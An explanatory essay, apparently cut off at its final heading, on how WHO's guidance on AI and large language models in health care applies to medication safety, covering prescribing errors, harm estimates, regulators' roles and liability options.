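# Regulating Medical Language Models: WHO Guidance and the Medication Safety Gap

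## How medicines harm patients and who regulates medical software

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Patients ask LLMs about their pills, and software firms are adding them to the systems that doctors and pharmacists use for prescriptions. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, has advised governments on artificial intelligence in health care since 2021, and in 2024 it issued guidance on the large models behind today's chatbots. That guidance sets general duties of safety, transparency and oversight. These duties are hard to apply to medication safety, which means preventing avoidable harm when people prescribe, dispense, give, take and monitor medicines, because medication errors are so specific. For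 example, a patient may get the wrong tablet strength, or nobody may order a blood test the patient needs.

### One prescription from start to finish

Suppose a doctor decides to treat a 70-year-old woman's rheumatoid arthritis with methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system and that arthritis patients take once a week. At the prescribing step, the doctor considers her other illnesses and medicines and chooses the drug, the dose and how often she takes it. The classic error is to write "daily" instead of "weekly", because almost all other tablets are taken daily. Taking an ordinary weekly dose every day can shut down her bone marrow and kill her.

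Next, a pharmacist dispenses the drug, which means checking the prescription, picking the tablets, labelling them and handing them over. Methotrexate comes in 2.5 mg and 10 mg tablets, so a pharmacist who picks the 10 mg box by mistake quadruples the dose. The next step is administration, when a nurse usually gives the medicine in hospital or the patient takes it at home. A patient at home may take her weekly methotrexate on Monday, forget, and take it again on Tuesday.

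Monitoring continues for as long as the patient takes the drug. Patients on methotrexate need regular tests of their blood count, liver and kidneys. Typically, monitoring fails because nobody orders the test or nobody acts on a bad result. Some researchers divide the process into more steps. In *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care*, a systematic review for WHO, Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues (2024) count transcribing (copying an order from one record to another) as a separate step.

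### Errors, events and reactions

A medication error is a preventable failure at any of these steps, whether or not it harms the patient. If the pharmacist notices "daily" and phones the doctor, an error has still happened, though the woman is unharmed. An adverse drug event is harm to a patient from the use of a medicine, whatever the cause. If nobody notices and she arrives in hospital with a collapsed blood count, she has had an adverse drug event caused by an error. An adverse drug reaction here means harm from a drug that was used correctly. For example, methotrexate occasionally inflames the lungs of a patient who takes the right dose and has every test on time. That patient has had an adverse drug reaction, and therefore an adverse drug event, without any error. Some studies use "adverse drug reactions" more loosely to mean all adverse drug events.

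Panagioti and colleagues treat harm as preventable when it has an identifiable cause that somebody could change, and when a reasonable change of process, together with following guidelines, would stop it from happening again. Prescribing a drug to a patient with a known allergy to it is a clear example. Researchers don't agree on the exact criteria, though, and harm that counts as unavoidable today may count as preventable once better technology exists. If medical software could reliably catch some obscure danger, for example, harm from that danger would become preventable in any hospital that failed to use the software.

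Much of the skill in prescribing is fitting a drug to a particular patient. A contraindication is a condition of the patient that makes a medicine unsafe or inappropriate. Pregnancy is a contraindication for methotrexate, which can damage the fetus. A drug interaction occurs when one medicine changes the effect of another taken at the same time. Trimethoprim, a common antibiotic for urinary infections, interacts with methotrexate because both drugs interfere with folate, a vitamin the body needs to make blood cells. Taking the two together can be fatal, even though each may be a sensible prescription alone.

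Patients with weak kidneys may need lower doses of drugs that the kidneys remove. The average level of a drug in the blood is proportional to the dose per day (or week) divided by clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug. Suppose the kidneys do a fraction *f* of that removal and now work at a fraction *k* of their normal capacity. Clearance then falls to 1 − *f*(1 − *k*) of its old value. With *f* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.5, it falls to 0.6, so an unchanged dose produces a blood level about 1.7 times as high, and the prescriber would have to cut the dose to 60% of the original to restore the old level. In practice, drug labels give cut-offs and fixed reductions instead of a formula. When the kidneys are very weak, doctors avoid methotrexate altogether, because kidney function that poor is a contraindication rather than a reason to adjust the dose. Kidney function also tends to decline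 with age, so a dose that was right at 70 may be too high at 75 even if the prescription hasn't changed.

### How much harm medicines do

Panagioti and colleagues pooled 100 studies with 487,162 patients. About 5% of patients suffered preventable harm from medicines, with a rate of 7% in low- and middle-income countries and 4% in high-income ones. Of the preventable harm, 23% was severe or life-threatening. Medicines harmed 12% of patients when unpreventable harm is included.

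The 5% figure is less certain than it looks. Rates in individual studies ranged from almost zero to 90%, and the pooling method gave small studies nearly the same weight as huge ones. Among the rich countries, a study of 156 patients counted for almost as much as one of 99,797. Simply adding up the patients gives 10,237 with preventable harm, about 2% of the total. The reviewers also found signs of publication bias towards high estimates. However, studies that relied on surveys or voluntary reports found less harm than studies that went through case notes, so they probably missed some. The evidence comes overwhelmingly from hospitals. Only five of the 100 studies took place in primary care, and the review excluded care homes, so it offers little evidence about people who take their medicines at home, like the woman on methotrexate. The data probably support no estimate more precise than low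 single digits, and that estimate applies mostly to hospital patients.

The breakdown by step is more useful for thinking about software. Prescribing accounted for 53% of the harm, monitoring for 36%, administration for 22%, transcribing for 7% and dispensing for 4%. These add up to more than 100% because the reviewers pooled each step from a different set of studies, and only about a fifth of all the studies recorded the step. Prescribing and monitoring mostly involve working with information, such as reading a record, recalling facts about a drug or noticing that a result is missing, and developers now offer language models for this work.

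WHO often attributes nearly half of all preventable harm in medical care to medicines, as in the notice for its *Medication safety webinar* (2024). The fraction appears to come from two earlier reviews, one that found preventable medication harm in 3% of patients and another that found preventable harm of any kind in 6%. Dividing the newer 5% figure for preventable medication harm by the same 6% would attribute more than 80% of preventable harm to medicines, which nobody claims, so the ratio isn't very reliable. In England, medication errors far outnumber injuries. Researchers there estimated 237 million errors a year, 66 million of them potentially significant for the patient, while definitely preventable harm caused or contributed to 1,708 deaths. Other methods give very different totals. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and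 colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 1,700 to 22,000 deaths a year from medication errors in the UK.

### The campaign to halve it

On 29 March 2017 WHO (2017) launched Medication Without Harm, a campaign to cut severe, avoidable harm from medicines by 50% in all countries within five years. WHO's campaign page, *Medication Without Harm*, gives the estimated worldwide cost of medication errors as US$42 billion a year. Five years from the launch is March 2022, but the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, in *WHO Global Patient Safety Challenge*, gives the period as ending in 2024.

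Nobody knows for certain whether severe harm halved, because most countries did not measure it. In the government survey for WHO's *Global patient safety report 2024* (2024), 74% of countries endorsed the campaign, but only 27% had acted on all three of its priorities: high-risk situations, patients taking many medicines at once, and moves between places of care. About 21% had set a national target, and 17% had published an estimate of their own burden of medication harm within the past five years. At a WHO event in March 2024, Neelam Dhingra, the head of WHO's patient safety unit, acknowledged that measuring such harm remained a challenge, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Issues New Guidance for Reducing Avoidable Harm from Medicines*.

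The indirect signs are mostly discouraging. Panagioti and colleagues found preventable harm in 5.9% of patients in studies from 2020 to 2022, against 1.8% in those from 2000 to 2004, with a rise after 2017. Better reporting, perhaps prompted by the campaign, may explain part of that increase. It accounts less easily for Andrew Rochford's judgement, in *Why is it so hard to reduce harm from medicines?* (2024), that harm has stayed "broadly unchanged for decades". Rochford chairs the British working group that professional bodies set up in response to the campaign. *A better system*, a report on a trial of structured medicine monitoring in primary care, points to rising hospital admissions and deaths from medicines since the campaign's launch.

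Australia, which aimed for a 50% reduction by 2025, has seen less harm from particular drugs. The Australian Commission reports that unintentional drug deaths involving opioids have fallen 37% since 2018, and that hospital stays for insulin-related harm have dropped 10% from their peak in 2021–22. Neither figure measures medication harm as a whole. The global target was very probably missed, but the data are too limited to prove it.

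### What language models do with medicines

An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text so far. Developers train it on a vast body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Whatever it has learned about methotrexate is spread across billions of numerical settings rather than stored in a table of doses. A developer can connect the model to a drug reference, but doesn't have to. Normand and colleagues tested their model without access to the British National Formulary, the standard British guide to medicines.

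The most visible use of medical language models is answering patients. In *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2025) describe how a good medical chatbot should respond to a 55-year-old man who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and reports new muscle pain. It should connect the pain with the drug, bring up danger signs such as weakness and dark urine, and give his clinician a short note suggesting a blood test. Models also check prescriptions. Normand and colleagues gave a model the coded health records of patients in north-west England and asked it to flag any medication problem, cite its evidence and propose a remedy. A clinician then judged the output for 277 patients.

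Some products draft orders, turning a doctor's notes or speech into a complete prescription for the doctor to sign. Others reconcile medicine lists by comparing what a patient took before a move, such as a hospital admission, with what the new team has prescribed. Rochford cites a British audit from 2016 in which three in ten patients had a medicine accidentally left off their list on admission. Other products renew prescriptions by asking the patient screening questions and reissuing a drug she already takes. This is autonomous prescribing if no clinician approves the renewal first. Apart from how often models make mistakes, these uses differ greatly in who can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. A doctor can correct a bad draft before signing it, but the man with muscle pain may have nobody to check the answer he reads.

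### Who has authority over medicines, software and prescribers

Medicines regulators decide whether a drug may be sold and approve its official instructions, including doses, contraindications and known interactions. They also run pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines already on the market. Device regulators oversee medical equipment, which in many countries includes software. Whether a program falls under their rules depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning what its maker says it is for.

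Professional licensing bodies decide which people may practise and can discipline those who practise badly. Rochford explains that in the UK, newly qualified doctors must have completed a national assessment in safe prescribing. Some other professionals may prescribe independently, while others may prescribe only within a patient-specific plan agreed with an independent prescriber.

Countries divide responsibility for regulating medicines, devices and doctors differently. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates both drugs and devices, through separate centres, while the states license doctors. In the European Union, public agencies approve medicines, but private organisations called notified bodies certify the riskier devices. WHO supports national regulators of both medicines and devices. In its *Progress reports* (2025), WHO describes helping six more countries reach its upper grades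 for regulating medicines or vaccines. Under a different heading, it describes a 2024 tool for assessing how countries regulate devices.

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with arthritis to take her methotrexate every day. Nothing is wrong with the drug or its official instructions, so the medicines regulator has no faulty product to withdraw. The chatbot has no licence for a professional body to suspend. That leaves the device regulator, which can act if the program counts as a medical device, but the maker of a general chatbot may say that it has no medical purpose. If the model instead drafts the daily order and a doctor signs it, the advice is just as dangerous, but the licensing body can question the doctor.

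WHO has none of these powers over a national market, but its constitution lets its assembly of member states make binding rules in two ways. The assembly can adopt treaties, such as the 2003 treaty on tobacco, which bind the countries that join them. It can also adopt regulations on a few subjects, including quarantine and the safety of medicines in international trade, and these bind every member that does not opt out in time. WHO used neither method for its guidance on AI, which is expert advice and gains legal force only where a government or regulator writes it into its own rules.

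Countries sometimes make WHO's non-binding guidance compulsory. WHO issued its 19-item surgical safety checklist as guidance in 2009, and Brazil, France and other countries later required its use in their health systems. Even when governments vote formally for a WHO resolution, they usually remain responsible for carrying it out. In May 2026, WHO's assembly approved a resolution on monitoring the safety of medicines and vaccines, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Governments committed themselves to modernising their national systems, while WHO is to supply guidance, technical tools and support.

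## What WHO asks of governments, developers and health services

WHO has set out its advice on AI in health care in three main documents. In June 2021 it published ethical principles for all medical AI. In October 2023 it published advice to regulators, and in January 2024 it applied the 2021 principles to the large models behind chatbots. An expert group that WHO convened in September 2019 guided the 2021 and 2024 documents. Its members included specialists in ethics, law, human rights and digital technology, as well as health ministry officials.

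### The six principles of 2021

The experts deliberated for eighteen months and agreed on six principles. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which shares its main title with the 2021 document, restates them:

- **Protect autonomy.** People stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. Patients know what part AI plays in their care, and the law protects their data.
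- **Promote well-being, safety and the public interest.** Designers meet the regulator's requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy in well-defined uses. Nobody uses AI where it does harm that another method would avoid.
- **Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility.** Makers publish or document enough before release for the public to debate the design, and explain the system at a level its users can follow.
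- **Foster responsibility and accountability.** Trained people use AI under suitable conditions, humans supervise it at chosen points, and anyone it harms can seek redress.
- **Ensure inclusiveness and equity.** AI serves people of every age, sex, income and ethnicity, in poor countries as well as rich ones.
- **Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.** AI fits with the long-term needs of health systems, workplaces and the environment.

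Few people would disagree with these principles, but it is hard to say what they rule out. Suppose a program renews repeat prescriptions under rules that a doctor wrote last year. The doctor controls the rules but never sees the renewals. Whether a human is "in control" of those medical decisions depends on how much control the principle requires, which its short wording does not specify. The program would probably fail the stricter version in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, a 2026 legal paper, under which AI may assist clinical judgement but may not replace the autonomy of doctors or patients.

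In 2021, WHO recommended that regulators require evidence from prospective randomised trials, not just laboratory tests on existing data. In these trials, researchers decide what to measure and then follow new patients, and chance determines which patients get care with the tool and which get care without it.

A model can give the right answer in 95% of stored cases and still not help patients, for instance if busy doctors dismiss its warnings. It can even make care worse through automation bias, where doctors accept a machine's output and miss errors they would otherwise have caught. A test on old records would reveal neither problem, because no doctor takes part in it. A randomised trial could, but it can easily take a year or more. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a model may no longer be on sale by the time a regulator receives strong evidence about it.

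### Advice to regulators in 2023

WHO developed *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* in consultation with regulators around the world and published it in October 2023. It sets out principles for authorities that are drafting or adapting guidance. These cover documentation and transparency, risk management throughout a product's life, intended use and validation, data quality, privacy, and cooperation between regulators, makers, clinicians and patients.

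The part on validation does the most to make the 2021 principles usable. Analytical validation checks whether the software turns its input into the correct output, while clinical validation checks whether using it has the intended effect in real care. For example, a program that calculates kidney function correctly from a blood test passes the analytical check, but it passes the clinical one only if doctors who use it choose better doses.

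WHO suggested that regulators match the clinical evidence they require to a tool's risk. Randomised trials remain the best evidence, especially for the riskiest tools, but prospective studies in ordinary use may be enough for others. High-risk tools would also get closer monitoring after release. This is less strict than the 2021 recommendation, whose wording makes no exception for low-risk tools. It is also easier to defend, because hospitals will not run a randomised trial on every program that edits clinic letters.

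### The 2024 guidance and its two dates

WHO released its guidance on large multi-modal models on 18 January 2024, according to WHO's *Headlines* page. Sonicki counts over 40 recommendations in it (*Large multi-modal models*, 2024). A group of 20 experts from all WHO regions developed them, meeting every two weeks for about four months and settling the text by consensus.

WHO's website now dates the guidance 25 March 2025, which has caused some confusion. *Building bridges between public health and computer science departments in academia*, a paper from July 2026, describes it as a "2025 extension" of the earlier guidance. The text has very probably not changed. Sonicki cited the same WHO publication page in February 2024, WHO's list shows no revision, and *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* (Prisno, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still dates the guidance to 2024. The website summary opens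 with the same sentence as the 2024 text, but this is weak evidence because WHO's July 2025 brief on traditional medicine opens with it too. WHO did promise in 2024 to update the guidance as the technology developed, but it would presumably have announced an update.

WHO defines a large multi-modal model (LMM) as one that accepts one or more kinds of data, such as text, images or laboratory results, and can produce output of a different kind. It uses "general-purpose foundation model" to mean the same thing. Sonicki calls the terminology confusing, since a text-only language model becomes multi-modal only when it gains something like image input. This hardly matters for a regulator, because WHO explicitly includes large language models, so the guidance covers a chatbot that accepts only typed questions.

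### Five uses in health care

WHO sorts the uses of these models into five groups. In diagnosis and clinical care, a model might suggest a rare disease that the doctor hasn't considered, or draft a reply to a patient's message. WHO's concerns here include false answers, biased training data, automation bias and the gradual loss of clinicians' skills. Patients and carers also use models directly, to understand an illness or decide whether to see a doctor. False answers are more dangerous in this use because patients and carers usually have no basis for challenging them.

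Clerical work includes writing up consultations, translating and filling gaps in records. Apart from mistakes, the main problem is that a slight change in the wording of a request can produce a completely different record. In medical and nursing education, students can practise on simulated patients, but they may also learn to defer to the model. In research and drug development, models summarise papers and help to design new compounds, but they sometimes cite articles that do not exist.

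WHO's evidence for these recommendations was thin and is now old. In one study it cites, evaluators compared a chatbot's answers with doctors' answers to 195 questions from an online forum and preferred the chatbot's in nearly 80% of cases. In another, models asked to summarise a simple set of facts invented information 3% to 27% of the time. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. The recommendations mostly depend instead on two problems that remain. A model can give a false answer that looks just like a true one, and outsiders know little about the data behind it.

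### Developer, provider and deployer

WHO organises its recommendations around the "value chain", the series of decisions that turns data and computing power into a tool in a clinic. The developer makes the general model. The provider adapts it for a particular purpose by training it further or building it into other software. The deployer, which may be a health ministry, a hospital or a single doctor, puts the product to use.

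WHO divides duties among the organizations that build and use a medical language model because each controls things that the others can't. Suppose a technology company trains a general model, a software firm turns it into an assistant that drafts prescriptions from doctors' notes, and a hospital buys the assistant. If the model learned from outdated dosing advice, only the technology company can correct its training. If the assistant drops the patient's kidney results before passing the record to the model, the software firm is at fault. And if the hospital uses the assistant on a children's ward although the firm built it for adults, neither company may know.

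The roles can overlap. A health system that trains its own model, adapts it and uses it on its own patients, which WHO calls vertical integration, has all three sets of duties. A hospital may not realize that it becomes a provider as well as a deployer when it trains a freely available model further on its own records.

The chain works less well for a patient who asks a public chatbot about her tablets at home, because there is no provider or hospital between her and the developer. WHO says a developer that does not want its model used for health can discourage such use by refusing to license the model to makers of health products, blocking medical questions, or attaching a clear warning to any medical answer and directing the user to proper help. A developer that does none of these takes on responsibilities for health use. The warning option is lenient, since a chatbot could recommend a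 dangerous dose and add a line about seeing a doctor. WHO is stricter about software that supports clinical decisions, and notes that disclaimers do not exempt it from medical device law.

While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, some of the largest technology companies lobbied officials to exempt general models and regulate only risky applications. They argued that oversight of the models would shift the whole burden onto developers. WHO agrees that developers shouldn't be responsible for every use of their models. But it rejects putting the burden only on providers, deployers and users, who took no part in building the models and may not understand their limits.

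### What developers should do

WHO assigns developers the risks that arise while a model is being built, including bias, false information, weak security, loss of privacy, low pay for the workers who screen training data, and the energy and water that training consumes. It asks developers to keep their training data up to date and suited to the places where the model will be used, and to assess privacy risks before they process any data. It also asks them to involve clinicians and patients in the design from an early stage. Health Policy Watch's *Tackling bias, inequality, lack of privacy* reports that Keymanthri Moodley of Stellenbosch University, an outside reviewer of the guidance, stressed the need for data that represent the global South when the guidance was launched.

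WHO suggests two methods for finding faults early. In a "pre-mortem", the team imagines that the product has failed and works backwards to possible causes. In "red teaming", testers try to provoke bad behaviour in realistic conditions. For a prescribing model, a red team might enter the record of a patient whose penicillin allergy appears only in an old letter and check whether the model recommends penicillin.

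WHO also wants developers to disclose what data they trained on, so that providers can spot what is missing. Companies were becoming less open about this when WHO wrote its guidance. In its technical report on GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the training method and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. WHO calls such unwillingness to disclose inconsistent with its principle of transparency.

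WHO's request that developers design models for "well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy and reliability" is harder to apply. WHO carried it over from 2021, when medical AI mostly meant programs with one job, such as finding tumours on a scan. WHO says the new models are different because people can use them for tasks nobody trained them for. A developer that never planned for its general model to adjust doses for kidney disease can't state how accurate the model must be at that task, but the software firm in the example above can, because it chose the task. In practice this duty seems to belong with the provider, at least for general models.

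WHO advises governments to audit the early development of foundation models and to require or reward early registration of health algorithms. Registration would make it harder to hide bad results, as it does for clinical trials. WHO also says that governments and international agencies, including WHO itself, should issue target product profiles, which specify, before anyone builds or buys a product, the features it should have. It also recommends public investment in computing power and datasets that developers can use if they accept ethical conditions.

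### Approval before use

WHO mainly asks governments to assign a new or existing agency to assess and approve LMMs intended for health care. The recommendation applies "as resources permit", because regulators in many poorer countries already struggle to keep up with medicines. Sonicki also wants strict control, and argues that these models should be treated like a new drug or medical technology. The comparison with drugs is limited because a developer can change a model overnight, whereas an approved tablet keeps the same composition. Approval would therefore have to cover updates in a way that drug approval seldom does.

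Developers and providers carry the burden of proof. Regulators should not assume that a product is safe, effective or better than what clinicians already use. For a product that counts as a medical device, WHO says "the developer and/or provider" must show that it performs as marketed and meets the country's laws. This wording leaves each country to decide which company must produce the evidence. A provider should bear more of the burden the more it changes the underlying model.

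WHO quotes the 2021 call for randomised trials in its 2024 discussion of medical devices, but the recommendations that follow require only proof that the device works as marketed and complies with the law. "As marketed" is a weaker standard because a firm that advertises its assistant as saving doctors time could meet it with a study of time saved, without showing that patients come to less harm.

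To judge the evidence, a regulator needs information that companies usually keep to themselves. WHO suggests disclosure of source code, data inputs, the analytical approach and the model's weights, the numerical settings it learns in training. Governments may also ask for the results of the company's own tests. For a medication tool, these results could be the most useful item, because a regulator would learn far more about dosing errors from the company's record of the errors it found than from billions of weights.

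WHO also recommends laws that require developers and providers to carry out impact assessments, which study how a product may affect people's safety, privacy and rights. An independent third party should audit each assessment before the product is introduced and again afterwards, and the public should be able to read it. WHO warns that somebody has to check the auditors, particularly if they also sell tools or services.

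WHO says clinicians should not test unapproved tools for clinical decisions on patients outside an authorised trial. Governments may also allow experiments in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a product in real conditions before it has full approval. WHO thinks sandboxes may suit only countries that already have formal regulation of health products and data protection. It also describes American health systems that were piloting a model to draft doctors' replies to patients, with staff editing the drafts heavily. WHO does not say whether such a pilot would need authorisation, although this seemingly clerical task can involve clinical decisions, such as telling a patient to double her dose.

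Governments could also use consumer protection law to stop chatbots from manipulating people, or from using phrases such as "I think" and "I suggest" that lead users to see a human mind behind the answer.

### Duties after release

Developers and providers still have duties after a model is approved, because its output may change over time and people will use it in ways its makers didn't foresee. Once a model is in use on "a large scale", which WHO does not define, WHO wants governments to require audits and impact assessments by independent third parties, with published results. These should be broken down by type of user, for example by age, race or disability, because an overall average can hide differences between groups. A medication checker that catches 95% of dangerous interactions overall might catch far fewer in people over 80, who take the most medicines.

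Developers and providers should also keep supplying technical information while the product is in use. WHO says only that governments "could" hold a company responsible for false or toxic output that the company neither corrected nor took steps to avoid. Most of the other recommendations use "should", so the experts may have been less sure of this one or less united on it.

Deployers must not use a model where they know it is unsuitable. They have to warn users prominently of known risks and of errors that have already hurt someone. Sometimes they should suspend a product even if no law requires it. A hospital that learns its assistant has twice confused daily and weekly doses would have to tell its doctors, and might have to switch the assistant off while the provider investigates. WHO also asks deployers to ensure that products are affordable for buyers and available in the languages patients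 speak.

WHO also recommends that health ministries and universities train clinicians to recognise the limits of models and resist automation bias. Clinicians should tell patients when a model has contributed to their care and explain the risks. Panels of patients and professionals, which WHO calls "human oversight colleges", would oversee tools used for clinical decisions.

### Rights, risks and the question WHO left open

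WHO describes two ways a government can assess AI. In a rights-based approach, every tool must respect human rights such as dignity, autonomy and privacy, however small its risks or large its benefits. In a risk-based approach, the maker must supply more proof as the risk increases. The European Union chose the risk-based approach for its AI Act. WHO's examples of higher-risk functions include providing a prescription and advising a person with severe depression.

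A government that sorts products by clinical risk might never examine an app that reminds patients of appointments and sells their messages to advertisers, because the app is unlikely to injure anyone. A rights-based assessment would stop it. Grading by risk is more useful for a dosing tool that protects privacy perfectly but gets one dose in fifty wrong, because it helps the regulator decide how many errors to tolerate or how large a trial to demand. An assessment of dignity, autonomy and privacy gives little help with those decisions.

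A government can combine human rights standards with regulation graded by risk, and WHO comes close to recommending this. It treats human rights as a minimum for every health tool and allows grading by risk on top, but warns that governments may come to see the grading as a substitute for human rights.

WHO declined to say whether every foundation model should undergo such an assessment whatever its use, or only the largest ones. One worry was that rules for models of all sizes could "freeze in place" the dominance of the biggest companies, because only they could afford to comply. But rules limited to the largest models would miss small ones, which can recommend a fatal dose just as easily.

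The recommendations on approval cover any model that a company adapts for medical use, whatever its size. The gap in health care therefore mainly affects general chatbots that patients consult even though nobody sells them for medical purposes. As a compromise, the AI Act requires most developers of general models to document them and places heavier duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation. These duties don't include checking whether a chatbot gives correct medical advice.

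### Who pays when a patient comes to harm

WHO considers it inevitable that these models will injure people. It recommends that governments establish liability along the whole value chain, so that victims can claim compensation even when it is hard to say who was to blame. It discusses several ways to do this without choosing one.

Suppose the hospital's assistant drafts an order for daily instead of weekly methotrexate, a doctor signs it, and the patient's bone marrow fails. Under ordinary liability rules, the patient would have to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. The software firm can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the firm's changes to it, and both can blame the doctor. If a regulator approved the assistant, the companies may argue that approval frees them from all liability.

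A presumption of causality would help her with part of this. She would still have to show that one of the companies broke a relevant duty, for example by skipping a required test of dosing errors, and that the assistant's output was probably linked to her injury. The court could then presume that the breach caused the injury, and the company would have to prove otherwise. WHO took the idea from a proposed European directive on AI liability, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025. A separate directive on product liability treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases. EU countries must write that directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

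Strict liability goes further, because an injured patient would need to show only that an error in the product caused her injury, not that anyone broke a duty. WHO suggests that governments may wish to consider this standard for LMMs in health care, since companies are rushing poorly understood products to market. It accepts that strict liability might discourage the use of more sophisticated models. That would be bad for patients only if those models would have prevented more harm than they caused, which nobody can know without testing them.

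A compensation fund would pay the patient without deciding who was at fault, as vaccine injury funds do in some countries. It would probably get her the money fastest. But it gives companies little reason to improve their products unless their contributions rise with the number of claims.

None of these options helps a patient who doesn't know that a model was used in her care. The recommendation that clinicians tell patients when a model is used therefore matters for compensation as well as consent. When WHO surveyed its European Region in 2025, fewer than one in ten countries had liability standards for AI in health.

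### What WHO has added since

On 21 September 2026 WHO (2026) announced *Artificial Intelligence-related health research: ethics review and oversight*, a report with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers. WHO's specialists in research ethics, science and digital health produced it jointly to help make research that uses AI responsible and beneficial to everyone.

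The report concerns ethics review, a step that the 2024 guidance takes for granted. If clinicians may try unapproved models only in authorised trials, an ethics committee has to judge whether each trial is acceptable, as with other research on people. The committee would have to consider, for instance, what patients are consenting to if the developer updates the model halfway through the trial. Because the report is about research, it has less bearing on a hospital that buys a finished product or a patient who uses a chatbot.

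WHO does not appear to have replaced its 2024 guidance with anything newer on generative AI, and the overview in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* still includes that guidance among WHO's main texts. WHO's other recent work on AI is more specialised or organisational. The July 2025 brief maps uses of AI in traditional medicine, and WHO has set up a Global Initiative on Artificial Intelligence for Health with other United Nations agencies.

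### General advice without a regulator behind it

An obvious objection is that WHO's advice is too general to follow and that WHO can't enforce it. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, a paper from May 2026, rates the WHO guidance of 2021 and 2024 "partial" for coverage of a system's life cycle and "limited" for measurement indicators. The paper proposes a competing framework and rates it higher, so the ratings deserve some caution.

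The criticism is fair, at least on measurement, because WHO asks for the "necessary" accuracy without giving a figure for any task. A firm whose model makes one dosing error per 100 prescriptions could claim to comply, as could a firm whose model makes one per 10,000.

WHO's experts deliberately kept their recommendations general so that each would work in many countries and legal systems, and left the details to national regulators. A single error limit would not suit both a translation tool and an insulin calculator. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review from April 2026, uses the EU's AI Act as an example of how such principles become concrete obligations. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build in logs, allow meaningful human oversight and manage risks throughout the system's life. This is good evidence that a legislature can make such principles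 enforceable, though it is weak evidence of WHO's influence, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two months before WHO published its principles.

Some of the recommendations are also much easier to check than others. A regulator can find out whether a company published an independently audited impact assessment, or whether a hospital used an unapproved tool outside a trial. It would struggle to find out whether a developer "designed for values", as WHO also asks. A government turning the guidance into law could start with the recommendations it can check, which include most of those on approval and audit.

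Enforcement is harder in countries with weak institutions. *Foundation first*, an October 2026 paper on Somalia, describes a health sector in which the government, aid agencies, donors and private companies may all buy technology independently. It lists many national rules that Somalia still needs, including rules on validation, incident reporting and changes to algorithms. WHO suggests that countries without such laws or a capable regulator use public purchasing. A health ministry can refuse to buy a product unless the contract provides for disclosure of training data, quality checks and outside audits. That could work well for hospital software, but it gives the ministry no control over products it doesn't buy, such as a free chatbot on a patient's phone.

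## What WHO's AI guidance says about medicines and what it leaves out

The general duties WHO sets out apply to any model used in health care, including one that recommends or checks medicines. A text search of WHO's 2024 guidance on large models finds two mentions of prescriptions and none of dosing, drug interactions, contraindications, medication errors or pharmacists.

Most of the guidance's other references to drugs are about discovering new ones. WHO also notes that patients already take medicines and give themselves injections, and it lists access to essential medicines as a building block of a health system. It recalls an earlier hope that AI would help clinicians with difficult treatment decisions and catch clinical errors, but does not specify which errors. The only harm to patients from a medicine that WHO mentions is the adverse effects of vaccines, which it cites as a precedent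 for compensating people injured by AI.

### Prescriptions as paperwork and as a risk

WHO first mentions prescriptions in the chapter on clerical work. It expects models to take on the "pre-emptive writing of automated prescriptions", along with appointments, billing codes, insurance approvals and discharge summaries. The list comes from an article that Moor, Banerjee and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, so WHO may not have considered carefully whether prescriptions belong in it.

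The second mention is in the chapter on approval. Higher-risk functions need more proof, and WHO's examples of them include "providing a prescription or mental health advice to a person with severe depression".

These passages are hard to apply together because a single product can fit both. An assistant that listens to a consultation and prepares an order for methotrexate could count as either paperwork or clinical care. For paperwork, WHO's summary table lists the risks of errors and of answers that vary with the wording of the request, and for clinical care it adds automation bias and the loss of clinicians' skills. The maker of a clerical tool might only have to show that it accurately records what the doctor said, while the maker of a prescribing tool would presumably have to show that its prescriptions are safe. Because trials are expensive, companies have a good reason to call their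 products clerical.

WHO could reply that writing down a prescription is a clerical task, separate from the clinical decision about what to prescribe. That distinction holds if the doctor dictates "methotrexate, 15 mg, once a week, on Mondays" and the model puts each item in the right box. But if the doctor says only "start methotrexate" and the model fills in the dose and frequency, the model is making part of the clinical decision, and an error could kill the patient. The word "pre-emptive" suggests the model may go further and prepare an order from the conversation and the record before the doctor has decided anything. In all three cases, the doctor sees the same completed form and signs it.

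WHO doesn't draw a boundary, but a workable one would be whether the model supplied any drug, dose, frequency or duration that the doctor had not stated. Even pure dictation needs some care, since Panagioti and colleagues found that transcription errors harm patients too.

As a safeguard, WHO advises against completely automating "most" clerical work. It expects checking a model's output to be less of a burden than today's paperwork, which is plausible for a discharge letter. But to check a prescription properly, a doctor has to review the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines. That is most of the work of prescribing, so she saves little time unless she skips some of it.

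The higher burden of proof is also a limited safeguard. It depends on a government choosing to grade products by risk, and WHO does not describe what the extra proof should consist of or repeat the point in its recommendations at the end of the chapter. The wording is also ambiguous, because "to a person with severe depression" may apply to the prescription as well as the advice. If so, an order for an arthritis drug would not count as higher risk. WHO probably didn't intend this, but a company could argue for it.

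Calling a product clerical affects how much its maker has to prove, but shouldn't exempt it from the approval WHO recommends for any model intended for health care.

### The paper on pharmaceuticals

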